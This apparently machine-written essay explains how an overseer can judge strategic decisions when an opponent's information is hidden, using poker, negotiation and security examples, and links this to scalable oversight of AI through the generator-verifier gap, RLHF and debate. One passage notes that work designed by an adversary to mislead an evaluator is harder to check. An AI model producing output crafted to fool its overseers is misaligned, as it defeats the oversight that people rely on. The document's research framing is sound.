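# Judging strategic decisions when the opponent's replies are hidden

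## Strategic decisions and the person who must judge them

A strategic decision is a choice whose outcome depends on what other people choose, such as a bet in poker, an offer in a negotiation, a patrol at an airport or a plan for a military campaign. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, mostly takes the position of the person choosing. Often a second person, the overseer or judge, must evaluate the same decision. This may be the director who approves the offer, the commander who signs the plan, or the engineer who must find out whether an AI system gives sound advice. An overseer can also be a computer system, and the decision may come from a person or system more skilled than the overseer.

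Two poker players are contesting a $100 pot in the last round of a hand. One bets $200, the other thinks for a minute and folds, and the bettor collects the pot without showing any cards. A spectator knows that the bet worked this time, but not whether it was good. Seeing the bettor's cards would help, since betting $200 with the best possible hand and betting it with nothing are different decisions. But the spectator would also need to know which hands the opponent could have held, how the opponent would have answered a smaller bet with each of them, and how often the bettor makes the same large bet with a weak hand.

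### The basic terms

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which every player sees the whole position, but poker is a game of imperfect information because each player cannot see something that matters. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) gives a small example from business with the same structure as a poker hand. A startup has launched a new technology. A large software company has an even chance of having a strong competing product, and only the company knows whether it does. A strong company announces its product, but a weak one can either cede the market or announce a product anyway. After an announcement, the startup either sells itself to the company or stays in the market. The payoffs are profits in millions of dollars.

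| Company's position | Company's move | Startup's reply | Company's payoff | Startup's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Announce | Stay in | 20 | −4 |
| Strong | Announce | Sell out | 12 | 4 |
| Weak | Announce | Stay in | −4 | 20 |
| Weak | Announce | Sell out | 12 | 4 |
| Weak | Cede | None | 0 | 16 |

An information set contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. When the startup hears an announcement, its information set contains two situations, a strong company and a weak one, and the startup must respond to both in the same way. A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does, and with what probability, at every information set. Announcing is one of the company's moves, and one of its strategies is to always announce when strong and announce half the time when weak. This is a mixed strategy because it leaves part of the choice to chance,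 with fixed probabilities.

A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed strategy of the opponent. If the company announces only when strong, the startup's best response is to sell, for a payoff of 4 instead of −4. If the startup always sells, the company's best response is to announce when weak too, for a payoff of 12 instead of 0. If the company always announces, the startup should stay in, for an average payoff of 8 instead of 4. If the startup always stays in, a weak company should cede, so the company is back to announcing only when strong.

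An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. This game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, with the weak company announcing half the time and the startup staying in three times out of four. A weak company then expects zero from announcing (¾ × −4 + ¼ × 12), the same as from ceding, and the startup expects 4 from either reply to an announcement, so neither gains by changing alone.

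Each row of the table adds up to 16, so one firm's gain is always the other's loss. Subtracting 8 from every payoff would make each row add up to zero without changing either firm's preferences, and game theorists call this a zero-sum game. Turocy and von Stengel note that the game can also describe poker, with the company holding a strong or a weak hand and bluffing when it makes its announcement with a weak one. A weak company that follows the equilibrium strategy will lose $4 million on three of every four bluffs, so a board member who sees one of those losses learns very little about whether the strategy was sound.

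### Why AI developers care about the gap

The overseer's task may or may not be easier than the player's. Researchers use the term "generator–verifier gap" for how much easier it is to check a piece of work than to produce it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a large gap, since solving the puzzle takes many attempts and checking a full grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no gap, because the checker has to redo the sum. Checking can also be harder than producing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but testing whether it benefits a population would take years.

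AI training depends on this gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they rate highly. The method goes wrong when raters cannot tell good output from bad. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) described the problem with two lines on a graph. One is the difficulty of the tasks AI can take on, which rises as AI progresses, and the other is the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which does not. Leike expected the method to start failing around the point where the lines cross. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had similarly divided tasks into three levels. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can judge but not demonstrate others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. At the hardest level, the behavior is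 too hard to understand, or the flaw too subtle, for a person to judge unaided.

Wei turns the same observation into a forecast, "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Poker does well on most of these, since everyone agrees who won the chips and a computer can deal millions of hands. It does badly on the fourth because the outcome of one hand depends so much on luck. A takeover bid or a military campaign does worse, because checking a decision can take months or years and nobody can run a thousand bids or campaigns at once.

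In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviewed the state of the problem in *Alignment is not solved*. People could still read and understand what models produced, and much of the work on making models behave well relied on that. Leike wrote that supervising models whose actions people no longer understand was an unsolved problem, and reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after much of a year's research.

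### The result and the move

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike nonetheless argues that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of fields, with competitive games among the main examples. For a game to be worth watching, its audience must be able to tell who won, who is ahead and who is making excellent plays. Most of the audience could never play at that level, or the competition would be pointless. Soccer spectators look at the scoreboard, and spectators of the video game StarCraft look at each side's units and economy.

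Irving and colleagues use Go to make what seems to be the opposite point. They write that nobody can judge the quality of a move proposed by AlphaZero without being roughly as strong as the program, which DeepMind trained to superhuman strength by having it play against itself.

Most of the conflict disappears because Leike's scoreboards concern results, while the AlphaZero remark concerns a single move taken by itself. The two sides agree about results. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur who watches one game between two Go professionals can estimate which of them is better without being able to evaluate their moves, and Leike said of chess that "you could just look at who won". They still disagree about Leike's further claim that spectators can recognize excellent plays. The AlphaZero remark seems closer to the truth for play far above the spectator's own level. Someone who applauds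 a grandmaster's sacrifice has often learned from a commentator, a chess engine or the final score that it was sound, and Leike acknowledges that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult.

Verifier's law helps explain how a game whose results are easy to judge can produce moves that are hard to judge. The rules of Go settle who won quickly and beyond argument, so DeepMind could train AlphaZero on results alone until it made moves that no person could assess. In Go, an overseer can still use results to judge a move by having strong players continue from the position and seeing who wins. This is the basic idea behind the oversight method called debate.

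Hidden information makes the spectator's position worse, and the history of televised poker gives some idea of how much. American networks broadcast poker from the late 1970s, but viewers could not see the players' cards, commentators largely guessed at them, and few people watched. Cameras that reveal each player's face-down cards appeared on European television in the late 1990s and on American television in 2002. The World Poker Tour, which used them, first aired in March 2003 and became the highest-rated show its network had ever had. Better graphics and tighter editing arrived at the same time, so the cameras do not account for all of that success. Still, the episode fits Leike's principle only in a qualified form, since poker became popular after spectators could see more than the players.

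Seeing the cards can also mislead a viewer, because the camera shows only one situation from the information set the player faced. A viewer who sees that the opponent holds a full house will call a bet foolish, although it may have been right against all the hands the opponent could have held.

Organizers of AI poker contests have run into the same limits. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a poker tournament between language models on a public testing site that Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle. The organizers brought in well-known professionals to explain the play. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran seven leading models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands and scored them on nine aspects of play, such as how well they sized their bets. It criticized earlier benchmarks for using a single score, which conceals the kind of reasoning behind it.

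### Checks that must cover every input

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that verification is easier than generation. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth traces the intuition to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are easy to check and, most researchers believe, sometimes hard to find. Because that class includes only problems with easy checks, it cannot show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

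One commenter replied that an overseer need not accept hard cases. If a programmer submits an obscure program, the overseer can ask for one that obviously halts. Another reply was that verification becomes hard when there is an adversary, because the check has to work for every input the adversary might choose, and the adversary is looking for inputs that fool the checker. The standard example is that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

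The same defender of delegation also argued that a security flaw may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. The defender had looked at entries to a contest for programs with deliberately disguised flaws, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Another commenter objected that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left.

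This last exchange applies most directly to strategy, where the adversary is part of the problem. A strategy is good against a capable opponent only if it holds up against every reply the opponent could choose, so an overseer can show that it is bad by finding one reply that beats it. Under imperfect information, that reply must be a whole strategy that wins on average across the hidden possibilities, because a good strategy can still lose a single hand.

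Sending the work back for something simpler can also reduce the payoff in strategic settings. The software company could announce only when it is strong, a rule that any overseer would understand. The startup's best response is to sell whenever it hears an announcement, and the company then averages $6 million. The company's equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing, averages $9 million.

Two caveats in Leike's essay apply here. Work that an adversary designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work, and Leike mentions that even superhuman Go programs have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation remains when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world, as with suspect computer code that nobody dares to run. A commander reviewing a war plan similarly has to judge it before seeing how it works in practice.

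Wentworth later widened the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, claiming that most household goods are bad in ways buyers never notice and that work delegated to AI will often be bad in the same way. One reader objected that buyers have little time and need only choose well enough to improve their lives, which they often do. In another example from the discussion, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. Everyone can see the failure, but a worker who made one part cannot tell whether that part was to blame. The example applies to games and campaigns as much as to factories.

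### What stays hidden in each field

In poker, the opponent's cards and strategy are hidden. Players show their cards at a showdown but normally not when they fold, so even a long record of play has large gaps.

In a negotiation, each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still agree. An overseer who reviews a signed contract sees the price but seldom learns how much further the other side would have gone. This ignorance is harmless under some rules, such as those of the sealed-bid auction Turocy and von Stengel describe, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the item's worth to a bidder does not depend on anyone else's opinion of it, bidding exactly what it is worth to them is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. An overseer who knows that value can therefore approve the bid without knowing anything about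 the other bidders, whereas in ordinary bargaining the overseer would need to know about the other side.

In security, the hidden facts include what attackers want and how much they fear being caught. Turocy and von Stengel describe a software vendor deciding how often to inspect a customer who may be breaking the license. The customer gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 90 if caught, so an inspection rate of 10 percent leaves the customer indifferent between cheating and complying. If the customer would lose 200 instead, a rate just under 5 percent has the same effect. The right rate therefore depends on the customer's payoffs, which the vendor may have to guess, and anyone auditing the inspection policy has to make the same guess.

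In war, a commander's staff may know roughly where enemy forces are but not what the enemy intends to do with them. The enemy can also change its plan after seeing the first moves. The overseer here is usually the commander, who has to choose among several candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. The commander must choose before any of them has been tested against the enemy, and only the chosen plan will be tested that way.

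## Why a move's value depends on the opponent and on the player's other moves

In chess, a judge can evaluate a move from the position it leads to, because nothing outside that position affects who should win from there. The value of a poker bet, by contrast, depends on how the opponent would respond and on what the bettor would have done with other cards. A game with three cards can show both effects exactly.

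### A poker game with three cards

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, reduces poker to a game small enough to solve completely. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in an ante of one chip and receives one card. The first player either checks (declines to bet) or bets one chip. After a bet, the opponent can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins two chips. After a check, the opponent can also check, in which case the higher card wins one chip, or bet, in which case the first player must fold or call.

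Kuhn found that the opponent has only one equilibrium strategy. With a king, the opponent bets after a check and calls a bet. With a queen, the opponent checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three. With a jack, the opponent folds to a bet and bluffs after a check one time in three.

The first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, one for each number *a* between 0 and 1/3:

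- With a jack, bet with probability *a*, and otherwise check and fold to any bet.
- With a queen, always check, and call a bet with probability *a* + 1/3.
- With a king, bet with probability 3*a*, and otherwise check and call any bet.

Suppose the first player holds the jack against the equilibrium opponent, who is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. If the first player bets, a king calls and wins two chips. A queen folds two times in three, which gains one chip, and calls one time in three, which loses two, for an average of zero. Betting the jack is therefore worth (−2 + 0)/2 = −1. If the first player checks, a king bets and the jack folds, and a queen checks and wins the showdown. Both cases lose one chip, so checking is also worth −1. The same arithmetic for the other two cards gives these averages:

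| First player's card | Value of betting | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |

The best available values are −1, −1/3 and 7/6. They average −1/18, so the first player loses about one chip every 18 hands even with perfect play. Kuhn suggested that this disadvantage comes from having to act first.

The tie in the jack's row is like the weak software company's tie between announcing and ceding. If betting the jack were worth more than checking it, no equilibrium strategy would ever check it. A judge who compares the two moves against this opponent will find no difference, and so cannot mark any single bluff, or decision not to bluff, as right or wrong. The judge can still identify some errors from a single hand, such as betting the queen, which costs a sixth of a chip on average against this opponent, or folding a king to a bet,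 which is a mistake against anyone.

The tie disappears when the opponent plays differently. Checking the jack and then folding loses one chip whatever the opponent does, but the value of bluffing depends on how often the opponent calls with a queen. If that probability is *c*, and the opponent always calls with a king, the bluff is worth (−1 − 3*c*)/2. The bluff is therefore better than checking against an opponent who always folds the queen, because it loses half a chip on average, and worse against one who always calls with it, because it loses two.

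Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to notice and exploit weak opponents by giving it a record of every earlier hand against the same opponent. In three-card poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from the flawed opponents it had trained against. A comparison program that had no such record and trained only against versions of itself won about 0.03. Some of the profitable moves would look like errors to an overseer who judged them against equilibrium frequencies and had not seen the earlier hands.

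### The bluffing rate

When *a* is 1/3, the first player always bets the king. The first player always checks the queen, and calls two times in three if the opponent then bets. The matching rate for bluffing with the jack is one in three. We now change only that bluffing rate and let the opponent choose a best response.

The opponent's important decision is whether to call a bet with a queen, since the bet must come from a king or a jack. If the first player never bluffs, the bet always comes from a king, and the opponent should fold. If the first player always bluffs with a jack, half the bets come from a jack, so calling breaks even on average while folding loses a chip. If the first player bluffs with a jack one time in three, a quarter of the bets come from a jack. Calling then averages ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding.

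The next table gives the first player's average result in each of the six equally likely deals. In the middle column, the player holding the queen folds, but calling would give the same total.

| First player's card | Opponent's card | Never bluffs; queen folds | Bluffs 1/3; queen folds | Always bluffs; queen calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1/3 | −2 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −4/3 | −2 |
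| Queen | Jack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| King | Queen | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average of the six** | | **−2/18** | **−1/18** | **−5/18** |

The values in the two rows for the first player's queen do not change with the bluffing rate. Against a king, the first player calls two times in three and loses two chips, and otherwise folds and loses one, for an average of −5/3. Against a jack, the first player wins an average of one chip whether the opponent checks or bluffs.

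Against an opponent who takes advantage of the mistake, never bluffing doubles the first player's loss, and always bluffing multiplies it by five. The right rate is one in three, and each percentage point above it adds twice as much to the loss as each point below it. A player who bluffs at the right rate makes the same bet when bluffing as one who bluffs every time, so one observed hand cannot show that the frequency is wrong. The final score may not show it either, because an equilibrium opponent wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at any of these bluffing rates.

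The right bluffing frequency also depends on how the player plays other cards. When *a* is 0, the first player never bets the jack or the king, and never bluffing is part of a perfect strategy. But a player who always bets the king makes a mistake by never bluffing, because opponents can safely fold their queens. A judge who sees a player check a jack therefore needs to know how that player would have played a king. The stakes matter too, since Kuhn showed that the first player should never bluff if the bet is larger than the ante but smaller than twice the ante.

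### Payoffs in a part of the game that nobody reached

The right move can depend on payoffs in a part of the game that the players never entered. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, demonstrate this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin, which on average earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. The owner can instead choose "Play", and a second player then guesses how the coin landed. The second player wins $1 from the owner if the guess is correct and pays the owner $1 if it is wrong.

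If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells when the coin is heads and plays when it is tails, for an average of $0.75. If the guesser always says tails, the owner plays with heads and sells with tails, for an average of $0.25. The guesser's best strategy is to say heads 25 percent of the time and tails 75 percent. The owner then earns $0.50 by playing with heads and loses $0.50 by playing with tails, the same as by selling, so the owner averages zero. The guesser cannot lower this average, because the owner can guarantee an average of zero by always selling.

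If we swap the two selling prices, so that selling tails earns $0.50 and selling heads costs $0.50, the guesser's best strategy also reverses, to 75 percent heads and 25 percent tails. The guessing part of the game hasn't changed, and the owner has already declined to sell by the time the guesser chooses, but the prices still matter because they affect which coins the owner will play. With the original prices, an owner holding heads gives up $0.50 by playing, so the guesser can let that owner win up to $0.50 and concentrate on guarding against tails.

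An overseer who sees only the guessing part cannot tell which of the two strategies is right, even if the overseer knows all of that part's rules and payoffs. The same problem arises when a company puts one of its divisions up for sale. A bidder's suspicion should depend partly on what the company could earn by keeping the division, which the sale documents may not include.

Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to solve large games piece by piece. In a game of perfect information, a program can solve each part separately and combine the answers. Burch, Johanson and Bowling noted in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) that researchers had solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, was still unsolved, although it has only about 9 × 10¹⁷. Researchers later essentially solved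 it, but they had to treat the game as a whole.

### Beliefs as part of the position

Chess programs can't search the whole game, so they look some moves ahead and estimate the value of each position they reach. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. In this version, the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who does this, every choice is worth zero on average.

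A program that looks one move ahead and uses these values finds that all three moves are worth zero, so it can't work out the 40/40/20 split. A judge using the same values would approve a player who always chose rock. The values are calculated against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium strategy, but a real opponent would soon switch to paper.

In three-card poker, an opponent may hold a queen and face a bet from a player who always bets the king. The opponent's position is worth 0 if that player also always bets the jack, and −1 if the player never does. The cards and chips on the table are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the position's value without the probability that the bettor has a jack.

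One solution is to make those probabilities part of the position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a game in which each of two players receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually holds. Everyone then updates their estimate of which cards the players hold.

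This version is strategically identical to the original but contains no private information. Its positions, called public belief states, consist of what everybody has observed and the probability of every hidden situation each player could be in. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value, so a program can search through them much as a chess program searches through positions. ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built on this idea, beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

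A turn in the referee's game consists of 156 probabilities, one for each of three actions with each of 52 cards, while a spectator of the ordinary game sees only one action, taken with one card that may stay hidden. The approach assumes that everyone knows everyone else's strategy, because otherwise nobody could update the probabilities correctly. An overseer with access to a program's calculations may be able to read the program's probabilities directly, but usually has to estimate the opponent's strategy.

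Small errors in those estimates can change whether a move looks right or wrong. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows that a slight change in beliefs can completely change the best strategy while barely changing the value of the game. In three-card poker, a player holding a queen and facing a bet should fold if the first player bluffs 32 percent of the time and call if the rate is 34 percent. The wrong choice loses at most about three hundredths of a chip in either case. An overseer with imperfect information about the opponent will therefore do better to estimate how much a move could have lost than to label it right or wrong.

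### Changing one part of a strategy safely

A player who knows their own full strategy can work on one part of it without starting again. Poker programs often begin with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. As they play, they refine the strategy for the part of the game they have reached, which is called subgame solving.

The most obvious method is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, work out the probability of each hidden situation, and find the best strategy from there. In Coin Toss, suppose the owner's blueprint strategy is to play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. A coin that reaches the guessing part is then heads 60 percent of the time, so under this method the guesser always says heads. But an owner who expects this will sell every heads and play every tails, for an average of $0.75. Researchers call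 the method unsafe because it depends on the opponent's earlier play staying the same.

Burch and colleagues published the first safe method. It first calculates how much the opponent could win with each possible hidden holding against the player's original strategy. While solving the new part, the program lets an imaginary opponent take that amount instead of playing on. The imaginary opponent will play on with any holding that wins more against the new strategy, so the program adjusts the strategy to correct the weakness. The finished strategy is no easier to beat than the original.

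Brown and Sandholm improved on this by also counting what the opponent gave up to reach the current part of the game, such as the $0.50 that an owner with heads could have earned by selling. Their techniques were an important part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

They also compared the methods by exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does against its best response than an equilibrium strategy does against its own. In one small poker game, the unsafe method cut exploitability from 9.1 to 0.6 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the basic safe method cut it only to 5.4. In a larger game, the unsafe method raised it from 41 to 397, while the safe one lowered it to 23. The unsafe method often worked well, but its users could not tell from the method itself when it would fail badly.

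The safe method suggests a way for an overseer to check changes to a plan. If the player provides the full original strategy, the overseer can calculate what the opponent could gain with each hidden holding before and after the change. If none of these amounts has gone up, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the original. An overseer who has only watched the player's moves cannot do this calculation. The method also doesn't guarantee that flaws in the original strategy will be fixed. In one version of Coin Toss, the original strategy has the guesser forfeit a quarter of the time, which is never sensible, and the basic safe method may leave that flaw in place.

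These methods get much harder to use when hidden information is less orderly than in poker. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see much of the opponent's position. To decide what matters, a player must consider what the opponent might believe, what the opponent might think the player believes, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show an example in which nine such steps connect two quite different positions. A complete analysis could involve 10¹⁸ positions, compared with about 1.6 million combinations of hidden cards in two-player Texas hold'em.

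Obscuro reasons only a few steps deep about what each player knows of the other's knowledge. It drops a position from its analysis if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows the position is not the real one. This can discard a relevant position, so the method is not always sound in theory. In practice, Obscuro scored 85 percent over 1,000 games against the previous best program and proved stronger than the top-ranked human player.

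### How many steps ahead people think

People usually stop much sooner. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces out of 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to the general preference. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) explains that a simple entrant picks personal favorites, a more strategic one picks the faces that others will like, and one who reasons a step further picks the faces that others will expect others to like.

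Economists use a number game to study how a player's best move depends on what the other players do. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 0. The level-k model describes players who stop reasoning before they reach 0. Level-0 players do not think strategically, and economists usually assume that their choices average 50. Level-1 players expect everyone else to be at level 0 and choose about 33. Level-2 players expect everyone else to be at level 1 and choose about 22, and level-3 players choose about 15.

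It is unrealistic to assume that everyone else stops at the same level, so Camerer, Ho and Chong developed the cognitive hierarchy model. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) describes players in this model as expecting a mixture of all the levels below their own. For example, a level-2 player who expected equal numbers of level-0 and level-1 players would predict an average of about 42 and choose 28.

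*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an experiment in which first-round choices averaged 36.73 and tended to cluster around one or two steps of reasoning. Two-thirds of that average is about 24.5, so the level-2 choice of 22 would have been much closer to the target than 33, 15 or the equilibrium choice of 0.

Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied players' reasoning in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*. They put 72 people into teams of two and asked each person to suggest a number and write a message to persuade their teammate. The suggestions averaged 36.56, almost the same as Nagel's result three decades earlier. Research assistants then estimated the lowest and highest level of reasoning consistent with each message. Nobody went beyond two steps by the low estimates, while 12 people did by the high estimates,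 though none went beyond four. Only three of the 72 identified the equilibrium.

A judge who underestimates how deeply the other players reason will mark good choices as mistakes. Suppose a player in Nagel's experiment chose 22 because they expected others to think one step ahead. A judge who assumed that everyone else was guessing at random would call 33 the right answer and criticize the player for going too low. A judge who instead expected everyone to follow the equilibrium would overestimate the others' reasoning, recommend 0, and criticize the same player for going too high.

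The same disagreement can occur over a bluff in three-card poker. Suppose a judge thinks the opponent ignores what a bet might mean and calls with a queen half the time. Bluffing with a jack is then worth −1.25, which is worse than checking. But the player may expect the opponent to reason that only a king would bet, and therefore to fold every queen. The bluff is then worth −0.5, which is better than checking. The judge and the player disagree only about how the opponent thinks.

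Judges also cannot reliably infer how deeply someone reasons from their choices. Wang and colleagues tested this with a game in which two teams each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. In the basic version, a team gets 20 extra points for choosing exactly one less than the other team. A player who expects the other team to take the obvious 20 should choose 19, one who expects 19 should choose 18, and one who expects 18 should choose 17. In earlier experiments with this version, most people chose 17, 18 or 19.

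Wang and colleagues focused on a version that arranges the numbers in a row, from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. The bonus now goes to the team that chooses the number immediately to the left of the other team's choice. Starting from 20, the first step of reasoning leads to 11, the second to 12, and the ninth to 19. Yet most people chose 19 or 20. A judge who applied the standard model would credit those who chose 19 with thinking nine steps ahead, but the messages showed that many of them simply wanted a safe payoff.

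People's choices in the two-thirds game were essentially uncorrelated with their choices in the rearranged number game. The levels of reasoning in their messages correlated only weakly across the two games, at about 0.26. A judge who has studied how an opponent thinks in one game should therefore be cautious about assuming the opponent will think equally far ahead in another.

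## How hard judging is compared with playing

A judge who can accurately score any legal move can also play the game by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score. Choosing among *b* legal moves therefore takes at most *b* judgments. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so choosing a move takes at most a few dozen times as much work as judging one. For example, someone who needs a minute to judge a move accurately can find the best of 35 moves in 35 minutes.

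This helps explain the remark by Irving and colleagues that anyone who could judge AlphaZero's moves accurately could play about as well as the program, given enough time.

The Sudoku example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* has a far larger gap. A puzzle with 30 printed digits has 51 empty cells and about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them, too many to try even with a quick check for each completed grid. But that check works only on a completed grid, and a chess judge has to assess a single move. Judging a single digit in a half-finished Sudoku is nearly as hard as solving the puzzle, because somebody able to do it could solve the puzzle with at most 9 × 51 = 459 judgments, by trying digits in one cell after another.

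Conversely, someone who can find the best move in any chess position can judge a move by playing out the rest of the game, which might take a hundred further choices. In chess, accurate judging and perfect play therefore differ in effort by a factor of about a hundred at most.

### Where the argument fails

A fairly reliable judge can still be a poor player. Suppose that a position has 30 legal moves, only one of them good, and that a judge is right about each move 95 percent of the time. If the judge plays by choosing at random among the moves that look good, they will find the good one only about half the time, because on average one or two of the 29 bad moves will also look good. The same errors matter when a player privately tests many moves on the judge and submits one that passes.

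If the errors are independent, taking the majority of five judgments on each move would raise the success rate from about 50 to 98 percent. But a judge with a blind spot will make the same mistake all five times.

A player may also know the best move without being able to rank the others. Suppose two people take turns placing identical coins on a round table, without overlap, until one has no room left and loses. The first player can win by placing a coin at the center and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side. A first player who knows this trick plays perfectly, but can't use it to work out who should win if the first coin is placed near the edge instead.

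In games that need mixed strategies, such as three-card poker, a judge that scores every move perfectly may still not know how to play, because the scores do not determine how often to bluff.

Finally, the argument barely applies when there are too many options to score. A commander can divide 100 identical units among ten sectors in about 4 trillion ways. Judging one of these plans could be far easier than finding the best one, although the judge would still have to consider how the enemy would respond.

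### Complexity classes

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the work grows with the problem's size. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so in principle a finite table could hold the right answer for every position. Researchers therefore study versions of chess and other games on boards of any size. They sort problems into complexity classes, which differ in the time or memory that a computer needs:

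- **P** contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.
- **NP** contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME** contains problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the work may double each time *n* grows by one.
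- **NEXPTIME** contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains all the earlier ones. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Researchers have proved that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution. Most believe the same about NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

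Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, matched types of games to these classes. They used one family of games, in which players reverse arrows in a network, and varied the number of players, the information available to the players and the length of play. In each case, the question is whether a player or team can force a win from a given position. A game has bounded length if the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board. The table gives the hardest class each type of game reaches, with familiar examples.

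| Length of game | One player (puzzle) | Two players, perfect information | Teams, hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | NP (Sudoku, peg solitaire) | PSPACE (Hex, Othello) | NEXPTIME |
| Unbounded | PSPACE (sliding blocks, Sokoban) | EXPTIME (chess, checkers, Go under Japanese rules) | Undecidable |

### From puzzles to games

A puzzle is solvable if some sequence of moves works. If the game has bounded length, the sequence is short, and anyone can check it by making the moves. Computer scientists call such easily checked evidence a certificate.

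With two players, the question becomes whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is an answer, and so on until the game ends in a win. Showing one winning line is not enough, because the opponent may play something else. Suppose a player claims a forced win in ten moves, five by each side, and both sides always have 30 legal moves. The player needs only one answer to each reply, but the opponent can reply in 30⁵ ways, so the certificate must contain about 24 million lines of play. This is far fewer than the 590 trillion lines in the whole game, but it still grows exponentially with the game's length. Some positions have a shorter proof, but if every position in these games had a short certificate, NP and PSPACE would be the same class, which most researchers doubt.

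Leike cites both NP and competitive games to support the view that evaluation is easier than generation. But generalized Hex and chess are standard examples of problems that seem to lie outside NP, which would mean that a winning position doesn't always have a short proof that can be checked quickly.

Solving a bounded two-player game takes little memory, though it may take exponential time. A computer can follow one line to the end, record the result, erase the line and try the next, so it never has to store the whole tree of possible moves.

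Without a limit on the number of moves, even a puzzle may lack a short certificate. The shortest solution to a sliding-block puzzle can have exponentially many moves, so just reading it can take exponential time. A computer can still search for a solution using polynomial memory. In an unbounded two-player game, the players can also return to earlier positions and try something else. A computer can solve such a game by listing every possible position and working backward from those where a player has won, but the number of positions grows exponentially with the size of the board.

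### Teammates who know different things

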